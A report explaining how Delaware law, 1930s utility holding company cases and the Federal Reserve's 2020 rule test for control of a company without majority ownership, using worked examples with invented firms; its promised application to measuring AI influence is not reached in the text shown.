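# Regulatory Tests for Control Without Majority Ownership, and Their Use for Measuring AI Influence

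## How someone can control a company without owning most of it

Control without majority ownership is the power to direct or sway a company while holding less than half of its votes, and sometimes very little of its stock. Regulators, courts and accountants have tested for it for most of a century, because many legal duties fall on whoever controls a business, and that party often can't be identified from the share register. Their tests cover board seats, vetoes, access to information, contracts and commercial dependence as well as shares. The same factors offer a starting point for the newer problem of measuring an AI system's influence inside the organisation that uses it. In this report, the holder is the party whose control or influence is in question, and the target is the organisation that may be under it.

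### Shares, directors and officers

A share usually carries both a claim on the company's profits and a vote. Shares with the right to vote, chiefly in the election of directors, are called voting securities. In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, each share has one vote unless the company's founding document gives it more or fewer (Delaware Code, *Meetings of stockholders*). A shareholder's percentage of the votes can therefore differ from their percentage of the equity from the start. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public, its founder Ken Moelis had about 6.5 percent of the equity and 40 percent of the votes, according to *Contract Rights and Control* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2025).

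The Delaware Code's *Board of directors* provisions give the job of running a company to its board rather than its shareholders. Directors normally decide by majority vote. The board usually appoints the officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, who sign contracts, hire staff and prepare the papers that directors read. Directors may rely in good faith on those papers, so whoever writes them has some influence over the board without having a vote on it.

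A shareholder with more than half the votes in a company normally controls it. Suppose an invented company, Tarn Instruments, has a board of five and 1,000,000 shares with one vote each. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win the seats. A holder of 510,000 shares can give 510,000 votes to each of five candidates, and the other shareholders together can give no rival more than 490,000, so the majority holder fills all five seats. It can ordinarily also dismiss directors mid-term without giving a reason, and it wins any ordinary resolution.

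Companies can weaken a majority holder's control over board elections. Some split the board into classes whose terms end in different years, so a new majority holder may have to wait until a second annual meeting to elect most of the board. Others allow cumulative voting, in which each share carries as many votes as there are seats and the holder may give them all to one candidate. Suppose the Orrell Group, an invented industrial investor, owns 180,000 Tarn shares, or 18 percent. With five seats to fill, it can cast 900,000 votes for one candidate. The other 820,000 shares carry 4,100,000 votes, enough to give five candidates only 820,000 each, so Orrell's candidate wins a seat. In general, with *n* seats, a holder with more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the votes can secure one seat.

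Turnout also matters because only shares that take part count. If the holders of 600,000 Tarn shares vote, Orrell's 18 percent of the shares becomes 30 percent of the votes cast. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of the shares, so a little over a quarter of all shares could win a vote at a meeting that barely meets the quorum.

### Other routes to influence

Now suppose Tarn has neither cumulative voting nor board classes, and about 300 people hold the other 82 percent. Orrell cannot count on electing a director with its own votes alone, but it can gain influence in other ways.

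Orrell can bargain for board seats. Tarn needs money, so it signs an agreement that lets Orrell name two of its five directors. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite a finding that about 15 percent of newly public companies had shareholder agreements, some of which give investors a lot of power. At the software company N-able, the two lead investors could in effect name six of the eight directors as long as each held 20 percent of the shares.

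The same agreement can also let Orrell veto decisions such as new borrowing, the sale of a division or a change of chief executive. Ken Moelis's agreement with his bank required his consent for eighteen categories of board action, including mergers and lawsuits. A holder with enough vetoes can steer the company by blocking every option except the one it prefers.

Orrell's directors on Tarn's board see the company's budgets and product plans long before the other shareholders do, and Orrell may also have a contractual right to monthly accounts. This information lets Orrell object while a plan is still easy to change, though it gives Orrell no power to decide anything.

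Loans and other contracts can also give someone control. Orrell lends Tarn $4 million on terms that forbid large purchases without the lender's approval. Those terms matter more as Tarn's finances worsen. In a 2018 case about the software company Basho, a Delaware court found that an investor, Georgetown, had forced through a financing round that was highly favourable to itself and gave it "hard control". Georgetown then added one of its employees to the board. Its representatives ran the company through an executive committee and, with their allies on the board, turned down capital that would have weakened their control.

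Orrell might also buy 60 percent of Tarn's sensors. No document gives Orrell a say in Tarn's product line, but Tarn's managers will call Orrell before changing the line. This is business dependence, the target's reliance on the holder for revenue, supplies or services. It matters more when the trade is large and the holder is hard to replace. A customer Tarn could replace in a month has much less influence over it than one whose loss would close the factory.

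Last, Orrell can place managers at Tarn. It sends a finance chief who expects to return to Orrell in three years. She writes the forecasts that all five directors rely on, including the three Orrell did not choose.

Courts consider these things when they decide who controls a company. Willkie's *Delaware Chancery Court Holds Minority Shareholder* (2018) reports that the judge in *Basho* listed ties to particular directors, ties to the managers or advisers who present the options, contract rights that block other paths, and leverage as a key customer or supplier. A similar list from another law firm, Troutman (2021), includes lending relationships and the right to designate directors. An 18 percent stake, two board seats, a loan or most of the revenue might each leave Tarn room to refuse Orrell something, but all four together leave very little.

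### Why legislators care, and why one threshold is not enough

Many rules depend on who controls a company. In US banking, a company that controls a bank must submit to examinations, report its finances regularly, meet capital requirements and limit its other activities. The Federal Reserve's rule *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) gives two purposes for this: a bank's controller should have the money and competence to run it safely, and commercial companies should not control banks at all. US airlines must be under the control of US citizens. In accounting, a company must include the debts of the companies it controls in its published accounts. In company law, a controlling shareholder that does business with its own company may have to show a court that the deal was fair to the other shareholders.

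These duties are expensive, so investors have a reason to avoid them. If the legal threshold is 25 percent of the votes, an investor can buy 24.9 percent and get the rest of the influence it wants through a shareholder agreement and a supply contract. US bank law at first relied on a share threshold and on control over the election of most directors. Congress added a broader test in 1970 out of concern about stakes designed to stay below the threshold.

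### Bright lines, factors and presumptions

A bright-line test depends on one fixed fact, such as ownership of 25 percent of a class of voting shares. Anyone with the share register can apply it, and can see just as easily how to avoid it. A factor test weighs or combines several kinds of relationship between the holder and the target company. It is harder to evade because it still counts influence that moves from shares into a contract. But a holder may not know whether it counts as having control until a regulator or judge has looked at the whole relationship.

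Delaware courts used to decide case by case whether a minority shareholder controlled a company. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon compare two cases. In one, a trial judge held that Elon Musk, with 21.9 percent of Tesla's votes, was a controlling shareholder in the negotiation of his $55.8 billion pay package. In the other, the court found after a trial that Larry Ellison, with almost 30 percent of Oracle, did not control it. Both findings may have been right on their facts, since Musk was also what the judge called a superstar chief executive. But nobody could have predicted them from the percentages, and that uncertainty made it hard for companies to get lawsuits dismissed early.

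In March 2025 Delaware's legislature replaced the case-by-case approach with a statutory definition. A holder with less than one third of the votes now cannot be a controlling stockholder unless it has a right to bring about the election of a board majority (Debevoise, *Delaware Enacts Sweeping Changes to Treatment of Conflicted Transactions*, 2025). A holder with between one third and one half must have managerial authority and power equivalent to a majority owner's. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law on 27 February 2026, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) argues that the decision makes deals easier to plan. The court had already ruled in the Tesla and Moelis disputes, and *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, counts those rulings among the steps that protect Delaware's pro-business reputation.

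The 2025 definition makes the test for control more certain, but stakes the size of Musk's or Ellison's are now too small to meet its minimum. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon worry more about contracts. A separate 2024 amendment lets companies sign over to a shareholder decisions that used to belong to the board, yet the 2025 definition depends only on who can elect directors. Orrell, with 18 percent of Tarn and two board seats, could hold a veto over every major decision and still not be a controlling stockholder. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon would treat a shareholder as a controller whenever its contract lets it displace the board on the action being challenged.

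A rebuttable presumption falls between the two kinds of test. Under a presumption of control, a holder that meets a stated combination of facts is treated as having control unless it proves otherwise. Parties get fairly clear warning in advance, and an unusual case can still come out differently. But cases near the threshold take time and argument, and stakes just below it escape unless the regulator has a second test for them. Presumptions also vary in strength. Delaware now presumes that certain directors of listed companies have no personal interest in a deal, and a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut this.

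### "Controlling influence" and the utility holding companies

A 1935 US federal statute on electricity and gas combined a presumption with a factor test. By 1932, three holding-company groups controlled nearly half of the electricity generated in the United States, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*. Such groups were often pyramids. If one company owns 51 percent of a second, which owns 51 percent of a third, which owns 51 percent of a power station's operator, the top company controls the operator with an economic stake of about 13 percent (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51). State regulators could do little about groups that operated in many states.

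Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act, part of its *Public Utility Act of 1935* (1935). The act's test appears in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; application of chapter* (1997). A utility was a subsidiary of any holding company with 10 percent or more of its votes, unless the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered otherwise. To get such an order, the utility had to show that the holding company did not control it, that the utility was not an intermediary for control of another company, and that its "management or policies" were not subject to a controlling influence that made regulation necessary or appropriate. Below 10 percent, the SEC could still find a controlling influence after a hearing.

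The Act did not define the phrase. Warder (1941) complained in *Holding Company Act* that such a statute left so much to officials' discretion. The leading interpretation came from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Detroit Edison Co. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1941).

Detroit Edison supplied light and power to the Detroit area, and wanted a declaration that it was not a subsidiary of the North American Company, which held 19.28 percent of its votes. Another group held slightly more, 20.27 percent, but had no influence. It asked for board representation several times from 1926 onwards, and management refused every time. North American had organised Detroit Edison in 1903 and picked its whole first board. Almost four decades later, at least half of the eight directors either had links to North American or owed their connection with Detroit Edison to it. North American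 also collected $45,000 a year for ten years as Detroit Edison's financial agent. In November 1935, three months after the Act passed, Detroit Edison moved out of North American's offices to another floor of the same building. The court said it did this "for the sole purpose of avoiding" the Act.

The judges ruled against Detroit Edison even though they found no evidence of outright control. They held that a controlling influence can operate without visible force or formal authority, as long as it checks or directs what the target does. Those who have it need not always "be able to carry their point". The recent separation did not change the outcome, because North American kept a "latent power" to resume the old relationship, and Detroit Edison, which bore the burden of proof, had not shown that this power was gone. The SEC did not have to prove any harm to the public, because the Act was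 meant to prevent harm.

Another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reached the same conclusion in a harder case, *American Gas & Electric Co. v. Securities & Exch. Com'n* (1943). Electric Bond and Share held 17.51 percent of American Gas, which came to about a quarter of the votes cast at meetings, and no other shareholder had as much as 4 percent. In 1938 its president urged American Gas not to file a formal reorganisation plan with the SEC, but American Gas filed it anyway. The majority still upheld the SEC's refusal to release the company, and quoted an earlier SEC opinion that influence can arise as readily "from advice constantly sought as from command arbitrarily imposed".

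Justice Stephens dissented, calling the *Detroit Edison* reading a contradiction in terms because an influence that does not control cannot be a controlling one. In his view, "controlling influence" covered control through prestige, habit or one mind's command over another, while "control" alone covered control through share blocks and voting trusts. Both had to be effective in the present. Ordinary English supports his reading, but it would reward a holder for not using its influence while a regulator is watching, and Detroit Edison's change of floors suggests that companies would have done this. The majority's view lasted. The Federal Reserve later relied on *Detroit Edison* to interpret the same words in bank law, and Congress kept both the 10 percent line and "controlling influence" in the later energy statute, *42 USC 16451*.

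## The Federal Reserve's 2020 rule: ownership, board seats, contracts and business ties

In 2020 the Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own US banks, adopted a schedule of percentages for judging whether an investor has a "controlling influence" over a company. The schedule applies when an investor buys part of a bank and when a banking group buys part of another business, such as a young financial technology firm.

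### What the statute says, and what control brings

Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a holder controls a target if it owns, controls or can vote 25 percent or more of any class of the target's voting securities, or if it can decide, in any manner, who fills a majority of the board. It also has control if the Federal Reserve determines, after notice and a chance for a hearing, that it exercises a controlling influence over the target's management or policies. The first two tests date from the original 1956 act, which covered only companies with stakes in two or more banks. Congress added the third in 1970. The Federal Reserve calls the first two bright lines that are easy to understand, but concedes that investors often found it hard to predict the outcome of the third.

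Because the share test applies to "any class" of shares, a small stake in a bank can count as control. Suppose a bank has 900,000 class A shares and 100,000 class B shares, and each class elects its own directors. Someone with 25,000 class B shares legally controls the bank because they hold 25 percent of that class, even though they own only 2.5 percent of all the shares.

A company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company. It is then subject to examinations, reporting, capital and liquidity requirements, limits on its other business, and restrictions on its dealings with the bank, and it must support the bank financially. For an industrial group, the limits on other business are the most burdensome of these obligations. The company remains a bank holding company for as long as it controls the bank. Commenters on the 2019 draft of the rule contrasted this with the Change in Bank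 Control Act, a separate law under which the buyer of a large enough stake files a notice once.

The act also presumes that a holder with less than 5 percent of the votes has no control. It sets no presumption either way for holders with between 5 and 25 percent. Investors in that range used to rely on a few presumptions from 1971 and 1984, policy statements from 1982 and 2008, and what they could learn about decisions in individual cases. The 2020 rule collects most of that practice in one place and loosens parts of it.

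The Federal Reserve adopted the rule on 30 January 2020, with an effective date of 1 April. On 31 March it moved that date to 30 September because the pandemic had disrupted the economy and many companies wanted to consult its staff about existing investments. The framework did not change, according to a press release from the Federal Reserve (2020). Troutman's *Federal Reserve's Revised Control Framework Now Effective and New FAQs Issued* (2020) reports that the Federal Reserve answered four frequently asked questions on the day the rule took effect, including one about calculating total equity.

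As of December 2026, the rule appears unchanged since its adoption. The wording in a 2026 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control proceedings* matches the earlier editions. The Federal Reserve (2026) listed changes to Regulation Y, which contains the rule, in its November 2026 update, but they concern stress tests.

### The three tiers

The rule sorts holders by their share of any class of the target's votes, with thresholds at 5, 10 and 15 percent. Once a holder reaches a threshold, the Federal Reserve presumes control if the holder also has any one of the relationships listed for that tier. The table follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021). A dash means the relationship creates no presumption at that tier.

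| Relationship with the target | 5% or more of a class of votes | 10% or more | 15% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the board | 25% or more of directors | 25% or more | 25% or more |
| Directors' special powers | Power to make or block major operational or policy decisions | Same | Same |
| Chair of the board | – | – | Holder's director is chair |
| Committees that can bind the target | – | More than 25% of seats | More than 25% of seats |
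| Proxy contest | – | Rival nominees who, with the holder's existing directors, would make up 25% or more of the board | Same |
| Chief executive | Holder's employee or director has the post | Same | Same |
| Senior managers from the holder | Two or more | Two or more | One or more |
| Terms of business | – | Any business off market terms | Any business off market terms |
| Size of business, as a share of the target's annual revenues or expenses | 10% or more | 5% or more | 2% or more |
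| Limiting contractual rights | Any | Any | Any |

The Federal Reserve bases this gradient on the act, under which a holder has control at 25 percent and is presumed not to have it below 5 percent. It reasons that a holder near the top of that range is more likely to have influence than one near the bottom, and says its own experience supports this.

The rule treats a holder and its subsidiaries as one party, and the target and its subsidiaries as another. Otherwise an investor could own shares in a bank's parent company, do all its business with the bank itself, and have the two relationships counted separately.

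The tiers do not add relationships together. A holder with 9 percent of the votes, 22 percent of the directors and business worth 9 percent of the bank's revenue comes close on two counts but meets no condition. The Delaware judge in *Basho* would have considered all these facts together. The Federal Reserve can do so too, because the rule lets it find control on other facts, but it must make its case without a presumption.

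### Directors and managers

A holder with 5 percent or more of the votes is presumed to have control if it has a quarter or more of the board seats. Without triggering the presumption, it can have two directors on a board of nine (22 percent) but not three (33 percent), and only one on a board of eight, where two would be exactly 25 percent. The Federal Reserve called this a modest liberalisation. Under its older decisions, a holder with more than 10 percent of the votes that wanted to remain noncontrolling could often have only one or two directors, however large the board.

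The presumption can also apply to an investor with fewer directors if they can block policy decisions. For example, if a bank's bylaws require eight of its nine directors to approve any new lending policy, two directors can block one, so the presumption applies to a 5 percent holder with two seats. It also applies to a 5 percent holder with a single seat if that director has a personal veto.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control proceedings* (2023) defines a director representative as someone who represents the holder's interests on the target's board. Examples include the holder's current officers, employees and directors, anyone who held such a post within the past two years, and anyone the holder nominated or proposed. The two-year period prevents a holder from avoiding the definition by having an executive resign just before joining the target's board. An earlier draft also covered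 the holder's agents and the immediate families of its staff. The Federal Reserve dropped both after commenters complained that "agent" was vague and that a large employer could not keep track of its employees' relatives.

A holder with 15 percent or more of the votes raises the presumption of control if a director who represents it chairs the board, because the chair often sets the agenda for board meetings. At 10 percent or more of the votes, the rule also limits the holder's seats on any committee that can commit the company without asking the full board, since such a committee has nearly the board's power over those decisions. The holder can have up to and including 25 percent of the committee's seats here, so one seat of four is allowed but one of three raises the presumption. The limit does not apply to committees that only give advice.

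In a proxy contest, a shareholder asks the others for authority to vote their shares, usually to elect its own nominees instead of management's. The test counts the board seats the shareholder would have if its nominees won. A shareholder with 10 percent of the votes and two of nine directors meets the test by running a third candidate against management's, even if its candidate loses. Campaigns on other questions and threats to sell a large block of shares create no presumption of control. The Federal Reserve used to raise concerns about both once a shareholder had 10 percent of a class of voting shares, but it decided that shareholders should generally be able to campaign and to sell their shares.

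The rule also limits how many of the holder's people can work as senior managers of the target. It defines a senior management official as anyone who takes part, or has authority to take part, in major policymaking other than as a director. The Federal Reserve admitted that this definition is imprecise. Junior staff do not count toward the limit. A holder with less than 15 percent of the votes can also supply one senior manager, such as a finance chief, but not the chief executive. Doing so does not alone raise a presumption of control.

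### Business between the holder and the target

The Federal Reserve treats business dependence as a source of influence, so the amount of business an investor can do with a bank without a presumption of control falls in steps as its stake grows. For example, suppose a hypothetical bank, Calder, has annual expenses of $60 million and a supplier that owns some of its shares. With 9.9 percent of the votes, the supplier can sell Calder almost $6 million of services a year without a presumption of control. At 10 percent the limit drops to just under $3 million, and at 15 percent to just under $1.2 million. Many commenters thought these limits were too low, but the Federal Reserve defended them as reasonable and generally consistent with its past practice.

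The 2019 draft also counted trade that was large for the holder. The final rule measures trade only against the target's revenues and expenses, because a contract that matters greatly to the target gives the holder the means to interfere with it. A contract that matters greatly only to the holder gives it a motive to interfere but creates no presumption of control.

The figures are annual and consolidated and follow ordinary US accounting, with revenue meaning gross income before expenses. The Federal Reserve refused to exclude any kind of business, including arm's-length loans and deposits. It also refused a grace period for start-ups, whose revenues may be so small that one contract exceeds the limit. It thought a year was long enough to smooth out day-to-day changes.

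The rule considers the terms of a business relationship as well as its size. If a holder with 10 percent of the votes gets better than market terms, the Federal Reserve takes this as a sign that the holder already has influence. This presumption applies however little business the two do together.

Percentages of revenue and expense can miss a bank's dependence on a firm that is hard to replace. A firm that runs a bank's core payments software might account for 1 percent of the bank's costs and be almost impossible to replace within a year. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve keeps the option of raising controlling-influence concerns about relationships that are difficult to replace and necessary for core functions. It sets no threshold for them, so a holder with such a relationship has to ask the regulator or risk having those concerns raised later.

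### Which contract rights count

A limiting contractual right would allow its holder to significantly restrict, directly or indirectly, the target's discretion over operational and policy decisions. An investor with at least 5 percent of a class of votes is presumed to control the target if it holds one such right. The 2019 draft referred to "major" decisions, a word that the codified definition omits but the condition about directors' special powers keeps.

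According to the examples in the Code of Federal Regulations, a right may be limiting if it lets the holder restrict or significantly influence decisions about:

- the target's lines of business, or contracts that would put heavy financial obligations on it
- how the target uses the money the holder invested
- hiring, dismissing or paying senior managers, or the policy and budget for staff pay and benefits
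- mergers, and the purchase or sale of subsidiaries or assets
- investments and spending
- financial targets and limits, such as a debt-to-equity ratio or a ceiling on bad loans
- dividends, the redemption of senior instruments and the early repayment of debt
- the issue of more junior shares or debt, or changes to the terms of existing securities
- public offerings and stock exchange listings
- the articles and bylaws, unless the right is purely defensive
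- the choice or removal of an auditor, investment adviser or investment banker
- significant changes to accounting methods or to tax, regulatory or liability status.

The examples of rights that are not limiting are narrower:

- a say over new securities that would rank ahead of the holder's own
- financial reports and other information of the kind that common shareholders ordinarily get
- consultation at reasonable intervals
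- notice of material events
- promises that the target will stay in existence and obey the law
- contract rights similar to those of other investors, where that is standard in the market
- the right to buy enough new shares to keep the same percentage
- a duty on shareholders who want to sell to offer their shares first to the others or to the target
- reasonable steps to preserve a tax status or tax benefit.

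Both lists give only examples, so a right that appears on neither is classified by the definition. The safe rights mostly protect the holder's investment from dilution, subordination or surprise, while the limiting rights affect what the company does, whom it employs and how it pays for things.

Many of the limiting rights are ordinary loan terms. A lender with no shares in the target can hold all of them without being presumed to control it, because the Federal Reserve accepts that commercial loans need covenants. The presumption applies if the lender, or another company in its group, also owns at least 5 percent of a class of the target's voting shares. Commenters asked for an exception for standard covenants on market terms in loans with several lenders. The Federal Reserve refused, reasoning that a covenant gives the same influence wherever it appears.

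The rule makes an exception for a pending merger or controlling investment. A buyer can require the target to operate normally until the deal closes, provided both sides reasonably expect it to close within a year. The buyer can also require actions necessary for closing.

A banking group that buys 6 percent of a software firm may be legally barred from owning a stake in certain activities. If it makes the firm promise to stay out of them, the promise generally counts as a limiting right, even though its purpose is legal compliance. A safer option is to negotiate a reasonable, non-punitive way to reduce its own stake if the firm takes up one of those activities. The Federal Reserve did not settle how to treat another common arrangement, in which several investors can use a veto only by voting together, and invited companies to ask its staff.

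### Information and consultation

Knowing about the target's affairs does not by itself create a presumption of control. A 9 percent holder can receive the reports that common shareholders get, hear promptly about material events and meet management every quarter. It can also get the information needed to determine whether a presumption applies to it. It can send a nonvoting observer to board meetings because the Code of Federal Regulations excludes observers from the definition of director representatives.

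Neither list covers privileged information, such as monthly management accounts or early drafts of product plans. The safe example is limited to information that shareholders ordinarily see. But the definition requires a restriction on someone's discretion, and a right to read a plan does not by itself impose one. The better reading is that such a right stays outside the definition unless it comes with power to delay or refuse.

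This is a much narrower view of influence than the courts took with utility holding companies, where "advice constantly sought" could be enough. Under the rule, a bank may consult its 9 percent shareholder before every important decision and follow the advice each time without the consultation clause creating a presumption of control. The presumption for management agreements might still apply, because it also covers informal understandings.

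### Presumptions outside the tiers

Several presumptions do not depend on the three tiers. One applies even if the holder owns no shares. It covers any agreement, understanding or management contract under which the holder directs, or has significant influence or discretion over, the target's general management, overall operations or core business decisions. Obvious examples of such a holder are a general partner, a managing member or a trustee.

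The next presumption concerns total equity, the holder's share of the target's voting and nonvoting equity combined. The Federal Reserve presumes control when this share reaches one third, whatever the holder's share of the votes. It reasons that a company listens to a large investor because it may need more capital, and because a sale by an unhappy investor would look bad to the market. A large investor also has a strong motive to interfere. The 2019 draft set a lower limit of 25 percent for holders with 15 percent or more of the votes, but the final rule applies the one-third limit to all holders.

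The calculation in the rule is:

total equity share = (holder's common equity + holder's preferred equity) ÷ target's total shareholders' equity

The holder's common equity is its percentage of the common shares, voting and nonvoting, multiplied by the book value that belongs to common shareholders. Its preferred equity is calculated the same way for each class of preferred stock. Suppose Calder has $90 million of equity, with $60 million in common stock and $30 million in nonvoting preferred stock. An investor with 5 percent of the common ($3 million) and 90 percent of the preferred ($27 million) has $30 million, exactly one third of the total, so the presumption of control applies.

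Losses can make the formula produce strangely high percentages. If a start-up has issued $10 million of preferred stock and its losses have reduced total equity to $4 million, its common equity is minus $6 million. The formula counts the holder's share of that negative amount as zero, so a bank with a fifth of the preferred stock has $2 million of the $4 million, or 50 percent. Commenters pointed out this problem, but the Federal Reserve kept the formula. It may treat shares that function like debt as debt, and debt that functions like shares as shares, but it expects to do either only rarely. A holder must recalculate its percentage when it acquires more equity but not when it sells some.

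The Federal Reserve also presumes control when the holder consolidates the target in its accounts under US accounting principles, which can happen through contracts alone. The equity method, a weaker accounting link, creates no presumption. Commenters had objected that such a presumption would in practice move the threshold to about 20 percent of the votes.

Under a separate presumption for investment funds, an adviser controls a fund it advises if it also holds at least 5 percent of any class of the fund's voting securities or 25 percent of its total equity. The presumption does not apply during the fund's first 12 months if the adviser organised and sponsored it, because whoever starts a fund necessarily owns all of it at first.

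Finally, the rule is stricter for a holder that used to have control than for a new investor. If a holder met either of the two bright-line tests at any time in the past two years and keeps 15 percent or more of a class of voting securities, the Federal Reserve presumes that it still has control. The Federal Reserve relies on the 1943 *American Gas* decision, in which the court thought that influence built up over a long period does not end as soon as the shares are transferred. The presumption does not apply if an unaffiliated owner now has at least 50 percent of every class.

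### How to count the votes

A holder's percentage may be higher than its current shareholding. The Federal Reserve calculates the percentage both by number of shares and by number of votes, and takes the larger figure. It also assumes that the holder has used all its options, warrants and convertible securities to get the maximum number of shares, and that nobody else has used theirs. Suppose Calder has 1,000,000 shares outstanding, and an investor owns 80,000 of them and has warrants for 40,000 new ones. The investor's percentage is 120,000 out of 1,040,000, or 11.5 percent, so the conditions of the 10 percent tier already apply.

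The rule makes exceptions for instruments that give their holder no real prospect of votes. It does not count a right to buy shares only to avoid dilution, or a purchase agreement that has yet to close. Preferred stock that gains votes after six missed quarterly dividends counts only once the bank has missed them. The rule also excludes securities that cannot become voting shares while their present owner holds them and that gain votes only after certain transfers, such as those made in a widespread public offering.

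Other people's shares can count toward a company's total. If a company has at least 5 percent of a class of votes, the Federal Reserve adds the shares that belong to its directors, senior managers, controlling shareholders and their immediate families. It does not add them if those individuals have a majority of every class and the company has less than 15 percent, because the individuals are then more likely to be in control. An agreement that restricts how another shareholder can use its shares also generally gives the restricting party control of them. Exceptions include rights of first refusal, the terms of a genuine loan and short-term revocable proxies. Shares that a bank's trust department holds for clients mostly don't count, but if the target is a bank, the exclusion also requires that the trust department lack sole discretion over the votes.

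The rule takes almost no account of how the other shares are divided. It treats 18 percent of a company with 300 small shareholders the same as 18 percent of a company with a 60 percent owner, though the first holder may win most votes and the second may win none. The Federal Reserve recognised this but chose a simpler rule. It also worried that, if the other holdings counted, a holder could trigger a presumption without doing anything, because a large shareholder had sold its block to the public. The business limits can also be triggered without any action by the holder. A supplier with 10 percent of Calder's votes and $2.9 million of contracts is below the 5 percent limit while the bank's expenses are $60 million, but reaches it if they fall to $58 million.

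### The presumption of noncontrol

A holder is presumed not to control a company if it has less than 10 percent of every class of the company's voting securities and triggers none of the presumptions of control. The threshold used to be 5 percent, and that figure still matters in court and in proceedings where the regulator has made no preliminary determination. In those settings, under the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody can establish that a holder controlled a company at a time when it had less than 5 percent of every class, unless there was already a finding of controlling influence.

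If a holder has at least 10 percent but less than 25 percent and meets none of the rule's conditions for presuming control, it is presumed neither to have control nor to lack it. The Federal Reserve wrote in a footnote that it "generally does not expect" to find control in such a case. This gives investors some reassurance, but the Federal Reserve can still find control under the rule.

When the Federal Reserve believes a holder has a controlling influence, it sends the holder a preliminary determination with the facts behind it. The holder has 30 days to respond, or longer if the Federal Reserve allows. It can offer a plan to end the relationship, apply for approval to keep it, or contest the finding with written evidence. A holder that does not respond loses the right to a hearing. If important facts are in dispute and the holder asks, the Federal Reserve must order a hearing or another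 suitable proceeding, at which the presumptions apply and the holder can try to rebut them. The Federal Reserve then issues a final order.

### A worked example

The Orrell Group, the industrial investor from the Tarn example, now buys 12 percent of Calder's only class of voting shares. It has two of the nine seats on Calder's board. One of its subsidiaries processes data for the bank on market terms for $3.6 million a year, which is 6 percent of Calder's $60 million of expenses. Orrell has no vetoes, none of its people manage the bank, and its share of Calder's total equity is also 12 percent.

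Orrell meets neither bright-line test, since it has less than 25 percent of the votes and cannot choose a board majority. At the 5 percent tier, its two directors out of nine (22 percent) are below the 25 percent limit, and its business, at 6 percent of expenses, is below the 10 percent limit. At the 10 percent tier, the limit for business falls to 5 percent. Orrell's 6 percent exceeds that, so the Federal Reserve presumes that Orrell controls Calder.

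Orrell then sells a quarter of its stake and keeps 9 percent. Its directors and contract stay the same, but the limit on business returns to 10 percent and no condition applies. Because it has less than 10 percent of the votes, it also gains the presumption of noncontrol.

Next, Calder gives Orrell a veto over the appointment of its chief executive. The veto is a limiting contractual right, and at 9 percent of the votes, one such right is enough to bring back the presumption of control. A right to be consulted about the appointment would not have done so. The table shows these results and some variations. Unless otherwise noted, Orrell has two of nine directors and the $3.6 million contract.

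| Orrell's votes | Change | Condition that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | None | Business of 5% or more, at the 10% tier | Presumption of control |
| 12% | Contract falls to $2.4 million, or 4% of expenses | None | No presumption either way |
| 9% | None | None | Presumption of noncontrol |
| 9% | Right to be consulted about the chief executive | None | Presumption of noncontrol |
| 9% | Veto over the choice of chief executive | Limiting contractual right, at the 5% tier | Presumption of control |
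| 9% | Calder reduces its board to eight seats, and Orrell keeps two | 25% of directors, at the 5% tier | Presumption of control |
| 4.9% | Veto over the choice of chief executive | None | Presumption of noncontrol |

With 12 percent of the votes, Orrell could rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that Calder can easily find another data processor. Or it could cut the contract below $3 million, sell shares until it had less than 10 percent, or apply to become a bank holding company and accept limits on its industrial business. Selling shares is probably the simplest option, and Orrell would keep its directors on Calder's board and its data-processing contract.

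## How the Federal Reserve's test has been argued over and applied

Orrell can work out the limits on its stake in Calder by reading the Federal Reserve's rule. Before 2020, it would have had to work out much of this from old decisions and conversations with Federal Reserve staff.

### Practice before 2020

According to the law firm Goodwin (2019), investors treated the few published presumptions as bright lines, studied whatever other guidance existed and consulted Federal Reserve staff. At the time, the Federal Reserve considered roughly the same factors as it does now, along with whether other large shareholders could resist the investor, but it weighed them case by case.

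Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, criticised this system in April 2019, when the draft rule came before its governors. Manatt's *Passive-Aggressive* quotes his complaint that the framework had developed through "a Delphic and hermetic process", generally without public comment. In *Opening Statement on Proposal to Revise the Board's Control Rules*, Quarles (2019) also said this mattered because control determines how far the agency's authority extends. An investor that could not find the standards could not be sure whether it was subject to supervision. The chair, Jerome Powell (2019), was milder in an opening statement of the same title, describing complex precedents that the public could find difficult to apply with confidence.

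Some commenters thought the old system worked well. They warned that a looser rule would let companies gain influence over banks without accepting bank regulation, and that deals vary too much for fixed standards. The Federal Reserve replied that its changes were "generally technical in nature" and that it expected no major effect on the industry. The law firm White & Case (2020) thought the rule loosened the standards in several significant ways. White & Case's description seems more accurate for investors with more than 10 percent of the votes, because the rule relaxed the limits on their board seats and shareholder campaigns.

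### Patagonia: a company that claimed to have control

Investors usually deny having a controlling influence, but Patagonia Corporation, an Arizona company that owned one bank, claimed to have such influence, and the Federal Reserve disagreed.

Until 1970, the Bank Holding Company Act did not cover companies with a single bank. When Congress brought them in, it barred them from most other kinds of business but let them continue activities that they or their subsidiaries were engaged in on 30 June 1968. On that date, Patagonia owned 20.005 percent of Pima Savings and Loan Association in Tucson and had three of its fifteen directors. It bought the rest of Pima before the new law took effect. In 1973, the Federal Reserve ordered Patagonia to sell everything above the original 20.005 percent by the end of 1980. Patagonia argued that it already had a controlling influence over Pima in June 1968,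 so Pima was its subsidiary at the time and it was entitled to keep the whole company.

Patagonia supplied statements from its three directors on Pima's board and from three other Pima directors about how strongly it influenced Pima. The Federal Reserve pointed to the prestige of some of the other directors and the short time Patagonia's directors had served. It also contended that other shareholders had formed a voting trust to resist Patagonia and were talking to rival buyers. It argued that the controlling-influence test existed to help regulators reach hidden control, so a company could not invoke it to gain a benefit.

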